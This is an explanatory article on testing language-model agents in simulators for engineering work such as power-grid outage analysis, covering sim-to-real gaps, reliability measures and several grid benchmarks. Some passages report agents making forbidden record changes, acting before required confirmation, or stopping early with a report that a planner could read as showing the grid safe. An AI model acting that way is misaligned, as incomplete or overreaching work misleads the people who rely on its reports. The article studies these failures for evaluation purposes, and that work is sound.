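# Testing AI agents on multi-step engineering work: does success in simulators carry over to real use?

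## What it means for a simulator result to carry over

A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that repeatedly calls a software tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. Researchers now test such agents on multi-step professional work, such as studying a power grid, repairing a cloud service or planning the maintenance of industrial machines. Most of these tests run in a simulator, a program or test copy that stands in for the real system and responds to the agent's actions. A utility reading the scores, though, wants to know how an agent would perform on its own grid. How well simulator scores predict real results is an empirical question with several parts that are easy to confuse.

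In a small grid-planning task, a planner wants to know whether a regional network stays within its limits if one transmission line trips. The agent reads the case file, which lists the lines, generators and loads. It chooses a power-flow solver (a program that computes how much power each line carries), takes the line out and runs the study. It then checks whether the calculation converged and whether any remaining line carries more than its rating, and writes a report. A chain like this, in which later steps use the results of earlier ones, is a workflow. The software that supplies the model with its tools, instructions and memory is the harness. If the agent takes out the wrong line, it can do every later step correctly and still give the planner a fluent report with the wrong answer.

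### Checking what the agent did

In older tests of language models, a program compared the model's text with a reference answer, or a person judged its quality. An agent's text is weak evidence that it did the task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, list the ways an office agent can look successful but fail: it calls the right function on the wrong customer, changes a record before getting the required confirmation, makes an extra change that policy forbids, or writes an acceptable reply but leaves the database unchanged.

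The Thinkingbox test environment holds 507 business workflows, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. After each run, small programs check the final state of the records. Each check returns 0 or 1 and the score is the product of all the checks, so a single unmet condition fails the task. Two agents that reach the same correct state by different routes both pass. Many failed runs ended cleanly after valid actions that changed the records, and these failures would not have been visible in the agent's reply or its list of tool calls.

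In executable evaluation, a program checks what the agent's actions did. In the grid example, the evaluator (whatever decides if the result counts as correct) would open the saved case, confirm that the right line is out of service, rerun the solver and compare the overloads with those in the report.

The method needs a system that testers can break and reset hundreds of times, which rules out a working grid. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for using a substitute: real trials cost too much, endanger people or equipment, expose private data, and never repeat exactly. The survey also finds that methods for checking that an environment works correctly are well established, while there is little research on its fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the real thing. Researchers can therefore judge whether an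 agent succeeded inside a simulator much better than they can judge whether the simulator resembles the place where the agent will work.

### The gap and its four sources

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, take their definition from robotics and control engineering:

G = score in simulation − score in reality

The same measure has to stand on both sides. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks in the simulator and 65% of the same kind of task in use has a gap of 15 points. A negative G means that the simulator was harder than life. (For a cost such as travel time, where lower is better, the signs swap.)

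Liu and colleagues trace the gap between simulator and real-world results to four factors. The two settings can differ in what the agent observes (the observation gap), what it can do (the action gap), how the system responds (the transition gap) and what counts as success (the reward gap).

In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained traffic-signal controllers in one simulator and ran them in a second, which stood in for the street and was altered to introduce these differences one at a time. The controllers were not language models but reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did something similar for language models that call tools, using 22 kinds of disturbance traced to documented software faults or published studies.

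| Source of the gap | Traffic signals (Al Rafi and colleagues) | Tool-calling models (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues) | Typical loss of accuracy, tool-calling models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A lane detector fails, or covers only the last 10 metres before the stop line | A user's typing error ends up in the name of a tool | under 5 points |
| Action | A requested green light arrives 20 to 60 seconds late, or the signal rules forbid the switch | Two tools carry the same name | 10–20 points |
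| Transition | Rain or snow changes how drivers follow one another | The first tool call returns a timeout or a server error | about 30 points |
| Reward | The road agency also weighs emissions, near-collisions and fairness | A tool's name suggests that it is fast or cheap, and its description shows otherwise | about 40 points |

In the traffic tests, all four differences made the controllers perform worse. Late green lights hurt performance the most, while forbidden switches were among the mildest problems, even though both belong to the action gap. It is therefore hard to predict how much harm a mismatch will do from its category alone. Performance tended to drop more on congested road networks than on quiet ones.

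The formula also fails for the reward gap. The road agency's objective contained terms that only the second simulator could compute, so there was no simulated score to subtract from. Al Rafi and colleagues instead measured the shortfall against a controller trained directly on the true objective. A grid simulator that scores overloads but ignores, say, the number of switching operations has the same problem, and no amount of testing inside it will reveal the missing objective.

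The tool-calling figures need some care because they come mostly from small models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's o4-mini), and each task took a single request. More importantly, the timeouts and server errors hit the first tool call in every disturbed run, so the 30-point loss measures the effect of such a fault when it happens. If it happens in one task out of a hundred, it adds about 0.3 points to G. Estimating the gap from a stress test therefore requires fault frequencies from real operation, which a benchmark of this kind does not contain.

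Researchers also disagree about whether observation noise is harmless. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, ran 15,456 disturbed cases on seven models and found that disturbed tool outputs and observations did the most damage. Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as observation noise. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues count typing errors and rewordings, which the model reads before it calls any tool, while Zheng and colleagues include tool outputs. The result from Zheng and colleagues is more worrying for engineering agents, because they spend much of their time reading solver output.

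Language is the best-documented observation gap. Liu and colleagues report figures from a study by Luo and colleagues, who gave models the same tool-calling requests in several languages. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, had an error rate of 13.5% in English and 28.5% in Chinese. For the open model Qwen3-Next-80B, the rate rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the software accepted only English. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) calls this fault argument language mismatch and points out that standard exact-match scoring does not distinguish it from other errors.

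Newer models still do worse in languages other than English, but the causes are mixed. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, August 2026) translated a set of agent tasks into ten languages and tested seven agents, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Scores were 8.8 to 18.4 points lower than in English. The paper also traced Claude Opus 4.7's failures one by one and attributed about 55% of its gap to the model, 35% to defects in the translated tasks, and 10% to an evaluator that rejected correct work.

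### Three things "transfer" can mean

Saying that a simulator result carries over to real use can mean that agents succeed at the same rate, rank in the same order, or fail in the same ways. A simulator can predict one of these well and another badly.

Few studies measure success rates on both sides of G with everything else fixed. The closest ones concern *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which an agent serves retail and airline customers played by a second language model. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 real people on 165 tasks and kept the agent and the scoring the same. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave complete information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, and the agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

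*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers can either overstate or understate an agent's success with real people. The study sorted 18 retail tasks into six levels by how often the agent, GPT-4o, had succeeded with simulated customers. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time with American participants, a gap of +21 points. On tasks with a simulated rate of 0%, it succeeded 30.8% of the time, a gap of about −31 points. Some of that negative gap may come from how the tasks were chosen, since a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in five runs about a third of the time, but this cannot explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%. Across all six levels, the simulated rate averaged 50% by construction and the rate with people averaged 45.2%. The overall gap is only about 5 points because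 positive and negative gaps partly cancel, while the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign, was 15 points.

A simulator can rank agents correctly even when its scores are biased. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), robot control programs scored slightly higher in simulation than on real hardware, but the ones that did better in simulation also tended to do better in reality. A correct ranking is enough for a buyer choosing between two agents. Test designers use the term "predictive validity" for how well one set of results predicts another.

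A simulator's ranking mistakes matter more when the misranked agents differ more in real performance. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced a measure that accounts for this, called mean maximum rank violation. For each agent, it takes the largest real difference in success rate between that agent and any other agent the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages the results over all agents. If three agents succeed in reality 80%, 78% and 50% of the time, a simulator that swaps the top two scores 0.013. One that swaps the bottom two scores 0.187, and a buyer who trusted that ranking could choose an agent whose real success rate is 28 points lower.

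Robotics also has the most complete test of all three meanings. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) covers five models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The models were tested on matching tabletop tasks in three simulators and on a real arm, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. In one simulator, VLA-Arena, the ranking of the models matched the real one exactly when the testers reworded the instructions (a rank correlation of 1.0) but was unrelated to it when they changed the lighting and image quality (0.0). REALM had the highest average correlation of the three simulators, at 0.7. These correlations are uncertain because there were only five models, and a random ordering of five would reach 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time.

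On the real arm, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by rearranged objects. REALM showed the same order, but in VLA-Arena rearranged objects hurt performance most. An engineer who relied on VLA-Arena would therefore have worked on the wrong weakness. The kinds of failure matter most to whoever designs an agent's safeguards, since a safeguard against one mistake may not prevent another. Seshadri and colleagues also found that conversations with simulated customers brought out different failures from conversations with people.

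### What a chain of steps does to the success rate

Engineering workflows are long, so small error rates compound. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the job, then a job of *t* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*t*. A twenty-step job succeeds 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, but only 36% of the time if each step is 95% reliable.

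Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to some level *s*. The number is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where *p* is the agent's accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, an agent can take about 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step and about 69 at 99%. A four-point gain on a short test can therefore mean that an agent completes jobs about five times as long with the same chance of success. Likewise, a simulator that shows 99% accuracy per step when the agent achieves 95% in real use overstates the length of workable jobs about fivefold.

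Both assumptions fail in practice. Agents can catch their own mistakes, for example when a solver fails to converge, which strongly suggests that something in the case is wrong. Suppose an agent gets 95% of steps right and repairs four out of five of its errors before they do harm. Then only 1% of steps cause lasting damage, and the success rate on the 20-step job rises to 82%. If the agent repairs half of its errors, the rate is 60%. Such repairs are easy in a simulator with clear error messages but harder in a real system that accepts bad values without warning, so the ability to recover may also fail to carry over.

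Errors also come in clusters. If each step of a 20-step job succeeds in 95% of runs, but all the failures fall in the same runs, perhaps because one case file in twenty is corrupt, then 95% of runs finish without an error. If the failures never coincide, every run contains exactly one. So when the agent doesn't recover from errors, 95% per step is compatible with any overall success rate between 0% and 95%. For 99% per step the range is 80% to 99%, and the 82% that comes from assuming independent failures is near the bottom of it. Per-step accuracy alone therefore can't show how often a long job will succeed, and someone has to run the whole job to find out.

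Sinha and colleagues found direct evidence that a model's earlier mistakes lead it to make more. They had models keep a running total of numbers from a list, a task in which almost every model got the first step right, and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors a model's history contained, the more new ones it made. This matters only in work where the agent could otherwise have recovered, because elsewhere a single error already means failure. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. In September 2025, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode completed more than 2,100 steps of this task in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

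That task is about as clean as a multi-step task can be, with no ambiguous data and no tools that time out. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that in messier work, failures cluster at a particular stage of a run, and coding agents show measurable warning signs before they fail.

### Once in several tries, or every time

Language models give different answers on different runs, so testers repeat each task. Two measures with similar names summarize the results. The first, pass@k, is the chance that *at least one* of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which *τ-bench* introduced, is the chance that *all* k succeed. For a single task with a 70% success rate and five independent attempts, pass@5 is 99.8% and pass^5 is 17%.

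To estimate pass^k and pass@k, testers run a task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded, C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate of pass@k is the share in which at least one run succeeded, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). With six successes in eight runs, pass^2 is 54% and pass@2 is 96%. Testers then average each estimate over tasks.

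In results from August 2026, Li, Ko and colleagues ran each Thinkingbox task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If it had had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them all 20 times, so it must have been reliable on nearly half of the tasks and unreliable or unsuccessful on the rest. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of single attempts and solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% all 20 times. The gap between the two models was about 15 percentage points on single attempts and about 37 on tasks solved every time.

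The size of the language gap also depends on how success is measured. For Claude Opus 4.7, Caciolai and colleagues found a gap of 9.1 points when one success in three tries was enough, 14.0 points on single attempts, and 17.5 points when all three tries had to succeed. The agent could still find the solution in other languages, but less consistently.

Agents used in operations should be measured by pass^k. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, adopts it on the grounds that plants require consistent behaviour and can't practically retry. A control room that acts on an agent's switching plan also gets only one attempt. Pass@k suits work in which failed attempts use only computing time and an independent check identifies a successful one, such as an overnight search on a copy of the grid with a solver that verifies every candidate. Without such a check, a high pass@k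 is of little use because nobody knows which attempt to trust.

Even a perfect pass^k in τ-bench shows only that an agent is consistent under fixed conditions, because every repeat uses the same task and starting database and only the models' random choices vary. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency from robustness (how an agent copes when conditions change) and predictability (whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail), and concludes that a more capable model is not automatically more reliable. *Bank-World* (2026), a set of banking tasks, adds that pass^k predicts the results of new attempts only if the attempts are independent and the set-up stays fixed. In live use, the data, software versions and users all change.

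The number of repeats also matters. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that when every run of a task succeeds, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, although the true success rate may be below 100%. An agent with a true rate of 90% will pass all 20 of 20 runs about 12% of the time. The number of runs without a failure needed to justify trusting an agent with equipment depends on the failure rate its operators can accept.

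## Searching a test grid for dangerous double outages

The planner in the earlier example asked what happens if one line trips. Planners ask this about every line, transformer and generator because they can't know which one will fail. Engineers call such a loss a contingency. Security standards require a grid to survive any single credible outage, so engineers repeat the power-flow calculation with each element out of service in turn, as Huang, Kapoor and Louise explain in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (2026). This is called N-1 analysis because each calculation leaves out one of the grid's N elements.

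When a power line trips, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines and can overload them. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, supply a town that uses 180 MW. Each carries 60 MW. If one trips, the other two carry 90 MW each, which is within their limits. If a second trips, the last line carries 180 MW, overheats and soon disconnects too, and the town loses power. This grid passes an N-1 study but fails an N-2 study, which removes two elements at a time.

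A network with *n* branches (lines and transformers) has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of branches, which is 1,035 for 46 branches and about 50 million for 10,000. On a large grid, engineers therefore use quick approximate rules to decide which pairs to study in detail.

### A budget of 80 checks

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, June 2026) turns that decision into a test for agents. It uses the IEEE 39-bus case, a small standard test network in which a bus is a point where lines, generators and loads meet. The network's 46 branches form 1,035 possible pairs, and the agent has to find the most dangerous ones. It may check 80 pairs and must then submit a ranked report of 20. The task is set at eight operating points, each with different loads and generator outputs on the same grid.

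The agent has six tools. One summarizes the case. Two rank the pairs by quick rules. The base-loading rule ranks highest the pairs whose branches carry the most power before the outage. The other rule uses line outage distribution factors (LODFs), which estimate how much of a lost line's power moves to each remaining line. A checking tool calculates how losing a chosen pair would affect the grid, and each check uses some of the budget. A redispatch tool shifts output between generators, within limits, so that later outages do less damage. The last tool submits the report.

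After the agent submits, a hidden evaluator computes the severity of each of the 1,035 pairs. It adds up the overloads on the remaining branches, each as a fraction of the branch's emergency limit, and adds a penalty if the outage splits the grid into islands. No model judges the agent's prose, and the *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), a collection of 41 families of engineering tasks, also relies on a program that recomputes the results. The agent can't see the answers during a run, but the cases aren't strictly held out, because the code is public and anyone can compute the answers beforehand.

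The simulation budget is artificial on a grid this small. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (Konjicija and Peleš, 2026) reports about 0.02 seconds for one power-flow simulation on a 200-bus grid and 20 to 30 seconds for one call to a language model. At that speed, a computer could check all 1,035 pairs while the model chose its next step. The budget stands in for the limits that larger networks and slower studies would impose. In *AgentiGrid* (Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues, 2026), simulating one short circuit on a 10,000-bus grid took about 33 seconds, so 1,035 of those simulations would take more than nine hours if run one after another.

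### How the evaluator scores a report

Let S be the set of pairs the agent submits, V the set it checked, and T the true worst 20. The symbol ∩ means the pairs that sets have in common, and vertical bars count them. Mylonas and colleagues use three kinds of recall:

submitted recall = |S ∩ T| / |T|

evidence-backed recall = |S ∩ V ∩ T| / |T|

found recall = |V ∩ T| / |T|

Suppose an agent's 80 checks include nine of the worst 20 pairs, so its found recall is 45%. Its report names eight of the worst 20, which makes its submitted recall 40%. It checked only six of those eight and guessed the other two, so its evidence-backed recall is 30%. Found recall is higher than evidence-backed recall because the agent checked three dangerous pairs that it left out of its report.

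Regret measures something narrower, namely how close the agent came to the single worst outage:

regret = severity of the worst pair − severity of the worst pair the agent checked

An agent can have zero regret and poor recall if it finds the worst pair and little else.

Random checking can test the scoring itself. An agent that picks 80 of the 1,035 pairs at random should find 7.7% of the worst 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points by the standard formula for sampling without replacement. Over 400 random runs, Mylonas and colleagues measured an average of 7.9% and a standard deviation of 5.9 points. With both figures this close to prediction, this part of the evaluator evidently counts correctly.

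Mylonas and colleagues also want to penalise false-safe conclusions, which are unsupported claims that a dangerous condition is safe. They label the most severe 5% of pairs as dangerous, which makes 52 at each operating point. With D for this set:

false-safe rate = 1 − |S ∩ V ∩ D| / |D|

A report can list only 20 pairs, so it leaves out at least 32 of the 52 dangerous ones. The false-safe rate therefore can't fall below 32/52, or 61.5%, even for an agent that checks every pair and reports the worst 20. Random checking would score about 92%, so nearly all the useful differences between agents fall within about 31 points. Mylonas and colleagues define the rate but leave it out of their results tables, though it can be roughly estimated from the recall figures. GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model they tested, reported six of the worst 20 pairs on average, which puts its false-safe rate somewhere between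 61.5% and 88.5%.

A more basic problem is that the formula counts omissions as false-safe conclusions. One agent might write that it checked 80 of 1,035 pairs and can't vouch for the rest. Another might submit the same list and declare the rest of the grid secure. Both get the same false-safe rate, though only the second called dangerous pairs safe. To tell them apart, the evaluator would need a field where the agent states what it considers safe. The label "dangerous" is also relative, since it applies to the worst 5% of pairs even on a grid that could withstand every one of them.

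### A simple rule beats the language models

Mylonas and colleagues compared four language models with several scripts that had the same tools and budget. The table gives averages, with standard deviations for evidence-backed recall. For scale, the worst pair of outages had a severity of about 17.9.

| Method | Checks used | Found recall | Evidence-backed recall | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-loading rule | 80 | 0.519 | 0.519 ± 0.024 | 0 |
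| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 0.300 | 0.300 ± 0.214 | 0.69 |
| Mixture of three rules | 80 | 0.225 | 0.225 ± 0.025 | 0 |
| LODF rule | 80 | 0.081 | 0.081 ± 0.024 | 1.74 |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 0.081 | 0.081 ± 0.024 | 1.74 |
| Random checking | 80 | 0.079 | 0.079 ± 0.059 | 1.22 |
| Command-R-35B | 19 | 0.131 | 0.019 ± 0.050 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 28 | 0.013 | 0.013 ± 0.033 | 3.05 |

A script that checked pairs from the top of the base-loading list found about ten of the worst 20, while GPT-5.5 found six. GPT-5.5 had access to the same list, so it could have matched the script by calling one function and checking the pairs in order. Its average is quite uncertain because the test covered only eight operating points, but a rough 95% interval for the share of the worst 20 pairs it found runs from 0.11 to 0.49, which excludes the results of both random checking and the script.

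GPT-5.5's results also varied much more across operating points than either rule's. An agent that followed the loading list at four operating points and the LODF list at the other four would average 0.300 with a standard deviation of about 0.22, almost exactly what GPT-5.5 achieved. The match in regret is weaker (0.87 for such an agent, 0.69 for GPT-5.5), and confirming or ruling out this explanation would require the logs of GPT-5.5's tool calls. If GPT-5.5 did something like this, its weakness was in choosing a search method, since it used its full budget, repeated no checks and submitted a report every time.

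Qwen3.5 did all of that too, and its scores are identical to those of the LODF rule, so it evidently checked the outages at the top of the LODF list. That list did no better than chance here, although it sounds like the more expert choice because it estimates where the power goes after an outage. This is possibly because a distribution factor is undefined when losing a branch cuts off part of the grid, and several generators on this network connect through a single branch. After ten or twenty checks, an engineer would probably notice that the list was finding few dangerous outages and switch to the other list.

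The worst 20 pairs are similar in severity, so the recall figures exaggerate the practical differences between reports. They averaged 16.75, only 7% below the single worst. Even random checking typically found a pair 93% as severe as the worst. Most of these methods would work reasonably well for a planner who wants a few examples of severe double outages, but all of them would work badly for finding every severe case, since even the loading rule missed nearly half.

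Command-R and Mistral-Nemo, two smaller open models, failed in different ways. Command-R made only 19 checks per run but chose them well, with about 14% hitting one of the worst 20 pairs, against 13% for the loading rule and 7.5% for GPT-5.5. However, it usually stopped without calling the submit tool, and it submitted a report at only one of the eight operating points. The averages imply that this report contained three of the worst 20 pairs. As a result, its evidence-backed recall was only 0.019, although its found recall was 0.131. It also wrote branch numbers in the wrong format about 51 times per run, and the harness corrected them. Command-R would have scored much better under the benchmark's alternative scoring mode, which builds a report from whatever the agent has checked, but a planner waiting for its report would still have received nothing at seven of the eight operating points.

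Mistral-Nemo always submitted, and had checked everything it reported, but it used only 28 of its 80 checks and requested several twice. The unused checks explain only part of its low score. On average, 28 random checks would find about half a case from the worst 20, and Mistral-Nemo found a quarter of a case, so more checks of the same quality would not have given it a good score.

No language model attempted mitigation, although all of them had access to the redispatch tool. There was little to gain, as the one script that used the tool lowered the average severity of the worst 20 pairs by 7.7%, from 16.75 to 15.47. Still, an agent that finds a dangerous outage may do nothing about it unless asked, though a planner might assume the two abilities go together.

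### What the linear model leaves out

All these severities come from a "DC" power-flow model. Despite the name, it describes an ordinary alternating-current grid, in a simplified form that resembles the equations for direct current. If resistance is ignored, the power that flows from bus *i* to bus *j* is

P = V_i V_j sin(θ_i − θ_j) / x

where V is the voltage at each bus, θ is the phase angle of that voltage and *x* is the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. *Probabilistic N-k Failure-Identification for Power Systems* (2017) sets out the usual simplifications: every voltage equals its nominal value (1 "per unit") and the angles across lines are small, so that the sine of an angle is about equal to the angle itself. What remains is P = (θ_i − θ_j)/x, a linear equation that a computer solves very fast. The approximation is worst on a stressed grid, where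 voltages sag and angles widen, and a search for dangerous outages is a search for stressed grids.

Voltage is the most obvious omission. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) gives a worked example in which losing a line pushes two buses to 1.07 and 1.09 per unit, above the usual band of 0.95 to 1.05. A DC study can't detect this because it assumes both buses stay at 1.00. A planner who relied on it could approve a maintenance outage that raises voltage enough to damage customers' equipment, or lowers it enough to leave a district close to collapse.

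Lines also carry reactive power, which does no useful work but supports the voltage and uses some of the line's capacity. A line with a limit of 100 MVA that carries 95 MW of real power and 40 Mvar of reactive power has a total load of √(95² + 40²), or 103 MVA. The DC model counts only the 95 MW, so it shows the line as 95% full when it is overloaded. The model can therefore miss overloads that PowerAgentBench-SS scores. *A Linear Outer Approximation of Line Losses for DC-based Optimal Power Flow* (2021) tested several linear models directly by using them to plan generator outputs, then checking the plans with a fuller power flow. The plain DC model produced the largest violations, especially of generator capacity and line limits.

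A generator holds up the local voltage by supplying reactive power, and it can't do so any longer once it reaches its maximum. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) has 92 test cases built around this limit. In each case, the solver finds no solution to the full AC equations when the generators' reactive limits apply, but finds one when the limits are switched off. A study that leaves out the limits would therefore show a working grid where the operator would see a voltage collapse.

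The pilot also omits transformer tap controls, which can correct a voltage problem or move it elsewhere, and emergency ratings that depend on the outage. Operators often accept a brief overload if they can relieve it, so using one fixed rating in a study can lead them to fix harmless cases first.

*AC Assessment of DC Power Flow Screening for Data Center Hosting Capacity* (2026) uses the term "screening error" for the planning version of a false-safe conclusion, in which a project passes the DC check but exceeds the capacity found with the AC equations. For example, if a DC study finds room for 150 MW at a site and an AC study finds room for only 100 MW, a 120 MW data centre would wrongly pass the DC check.

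How often DC and AC rankings disagree on the 39-bus grid is an open question. The DC approximation's errors vary with the network, and *Voltage-sensitive distribution factors for contingency analysis and topology optimization* (2025) reports that it was particularly inaccurate in tests on a 2,869-bus grid. If only 12 of the worst 20 pairs under the DC model were also among the worst 20 under the AC model, an agent with perfect recall in the benchmark would have a recall of 60% against the AC ranking. This is the reward gap described in the previous section. Someone could measure it in an afternoon, since 1,035 AC power flows take well under a minute at the speed Konjicija and Peleš report.

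Even a full AC study leaves some uncertainty about which limits a set of outages would violate. *Performing Power Flow with EMT Models* (2026) compares conventional AC power flow with a much more detailed simulation of electrical waveforms. After a set of outages, the conventional method reported six fewer line overloads but more voltage violations. The test network also matters. For *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026), researchers added line and generator constraints to a standard IEEE grid before testing agents on it, because a grid with congestion and reactive-power problems is disproportionately harder to operate.

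### Short circuits and collapsed cases

A steady-state study calculates where a grid settles after an outage, while a dynamic study follows the seconds before it settles, when generators swing against each other and can fall out of step. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten possible short circuits and let them simulate three. A run succeeded if the agent chose the three most critical faults, recognised that one of them makes the grid unstable and tested only permitted remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded in all ten runs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, Haiku 4.5 in seven, and the small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in none.

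There are 120 ways to choose three faults from ten, so luck can't explain these results. Simply picking the longest faults wouldn't have worked either, because that would have included a harmless 200-millisecond fault and missed the unstable one, which lasts 160 milliseconds. But the agents could look up stored results for similar faults, and their instructions laid out the work in seven steps. The last step was to evaluate countermeasures, which is probably why GPT-5.5 tested remedies here but never did in the N-2 search. Most of Haiku's and Qwen's failures came from trouble operating the simulation software, not from poor judgement about the faults.

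Zhang and colleagues also tested whether agents could repair a faulty computer model of a solar plant by changing four controller settings. The model initially failed all eight quality tests, and agents had five attempts to make it pass. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten runs, typically on the first attempt, by cutting all four settings to about a tenth of their original values. Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine.

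RestoreBench, from September 2026, comes closest to supplying the physics that the N-2 pilot lacks. Each case is a grid snapshot for which the AC calculation fails, and the agent has up to ten moves to make the calculation work again. Each move raises or lowers a generator's voltage setting by 0.01 per unit, switches a device that supplies or absorbs reactive power, or shifts a transformer tap by one step. Mansutti and colleagues tested seven models on 46 cases from each of two grids. On the 89-bus grid, when the models had to write down all their moves in advance, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.6% of cases and Claude Opus 5 solved 47.8%. With tools and feedback after each move, both solved all 46, as did Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.

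These scores depend partly on a tool that tries up to 12 permitted moves with real power flows and ranks them by how much they help. The tool's description includes an instruction to call it first and then propose the top candidate. A short script could do the same, but Mansutti and colleagues don't compare the models with one. In the N-2 search, by contrast, the agent had two ranking tools and no hint about which to trust. The gap between 30% and 100% is therefore due partly to the harness and partly to newer models and a different task. Each agent also tried each case only once, and even 46 successes in 46 cases are compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%.

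More importantly for a security decision, a "restored" case in RestoreBench isn't necessarily safe. The success test covers generator limits and requires that every load still has power, but it contains no limits on line loading. Mansutti and colleagues deliberately left bus voltages out of the test and report them separately. PowerAgentBench-SS checks line loading but ignores voltage and reactive power. An agent could therefore get full marks on both without showing that any single grid state satisfies all the limits an operator must respect.

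### Newer models: prescribed studies and open searches

GPT-5.5 was no longer OpenAI's newest model by autumn 2026, but most later tests of grid agents used different tasks. Huang and colleagues adapted PowerAgentBench-SS to compare models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Their 15 tasks cover only single outages, and they rate these tasks at the easiest of five levels, where the agent runs one study on the network as published. The tasks don't require the agent to search a large set of outage pairs under a budget, so their results can't be used to update GPT-5.5's result of 0.300.

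Models from late 2026 are very reliable when the request specifies the study. Tsybina and colleagues specified the bus, the type of fault, its timing and the voltage limits, and ran 120 sessions with GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 on the 10,000-bus grid. In every session, the model issued the right commands and reached the right verdicts. The only notable errors were in the written reports. In two sessions, GLM-5.3 attributed another bus's voltage to the bus under study and reported a voltage drop of 0.026 per unit instead of 0.159. An automatic check that each number appears somewhere in the results would miss this mistake.

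Agents do worse when they have to decide what to study. Konjicija and Peleš asked four AI models to test single-line outages systematically on an AC model of a 200-bus grid and to identify the most critical lines by cost, voltage violations or infeasibility (no acceptable operating state exists after the outage). Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each ran once, and all found the line whose loss raises costs most, by 21.6%. Two outages were infeasible, which can mean a blackout. Every model except Sonnet found one of them, and none found the other.

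Sonnet stopped after seven of its 20 permitted rounds and reported that it had found no infeasible case. That was true, but a planner could easily take it to mean that none existed and wrongly conclude that the grid was safe. Konjicija and Peleš suspect that the models didn't look far enough down the list of heavily loaded lines, and that they prioritized cost because the request mentioned it first. A broader sweep of this grid, which has only 246 branches, would have found the missing outage.

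## Power-engineering calculations: near-perfect scores and errors in the scoring program

GPT-5.5 found only 30% of the worst double outages when it had to search for them. But in June 2026, the *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* showed that the same model makes very few mistakes when a power-engineering problem comes with complete data and a standard method. The benchmark, by Sergei Trashchenkov, has 41 families of tasks in eight areas, including short-circuit currents, protection settings, microgrid scheduling, restoration after faults and wind forecasting.

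### From task file to score

The agent reads a file containing the data, the constraints and the required answer format. It writes its answer to a second file and may add an explanation, which doesn't count towards the score. An evaluator then recalculates the relevant quantities.

One task concerns a short circuit on a 10.5 kV network. Engineers need the largest possible fault current so that they can choose a circuit breaker able to interrupt it. The international standard IEC 60909 gives

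I = c · U / (√3 · Z)

where U is the nominal voltage, Z is the impedance between the source and the fault, and c is a safety factor, here 1.1. If Z were 0.55 ohms, the current would be 12.12 kA. The evaluator accepts answers within 0.1%. An agent that forgot the safety factor would report 11.02 kA and score zero, and a breaker chosen on that figure could be too weak.

Scheduling tasks have many acceptable answers. A schedule that breaks a hard constraint, for example by draining a battery below its limit, is infeasible and scores zero. The cheapest feasible schedule scores 1, and costlier ones score a fraction of that. About half of the evaluators are exact for the small problem given. The rest use a simplified model, such as a linear approximation in place of an AC power flow.

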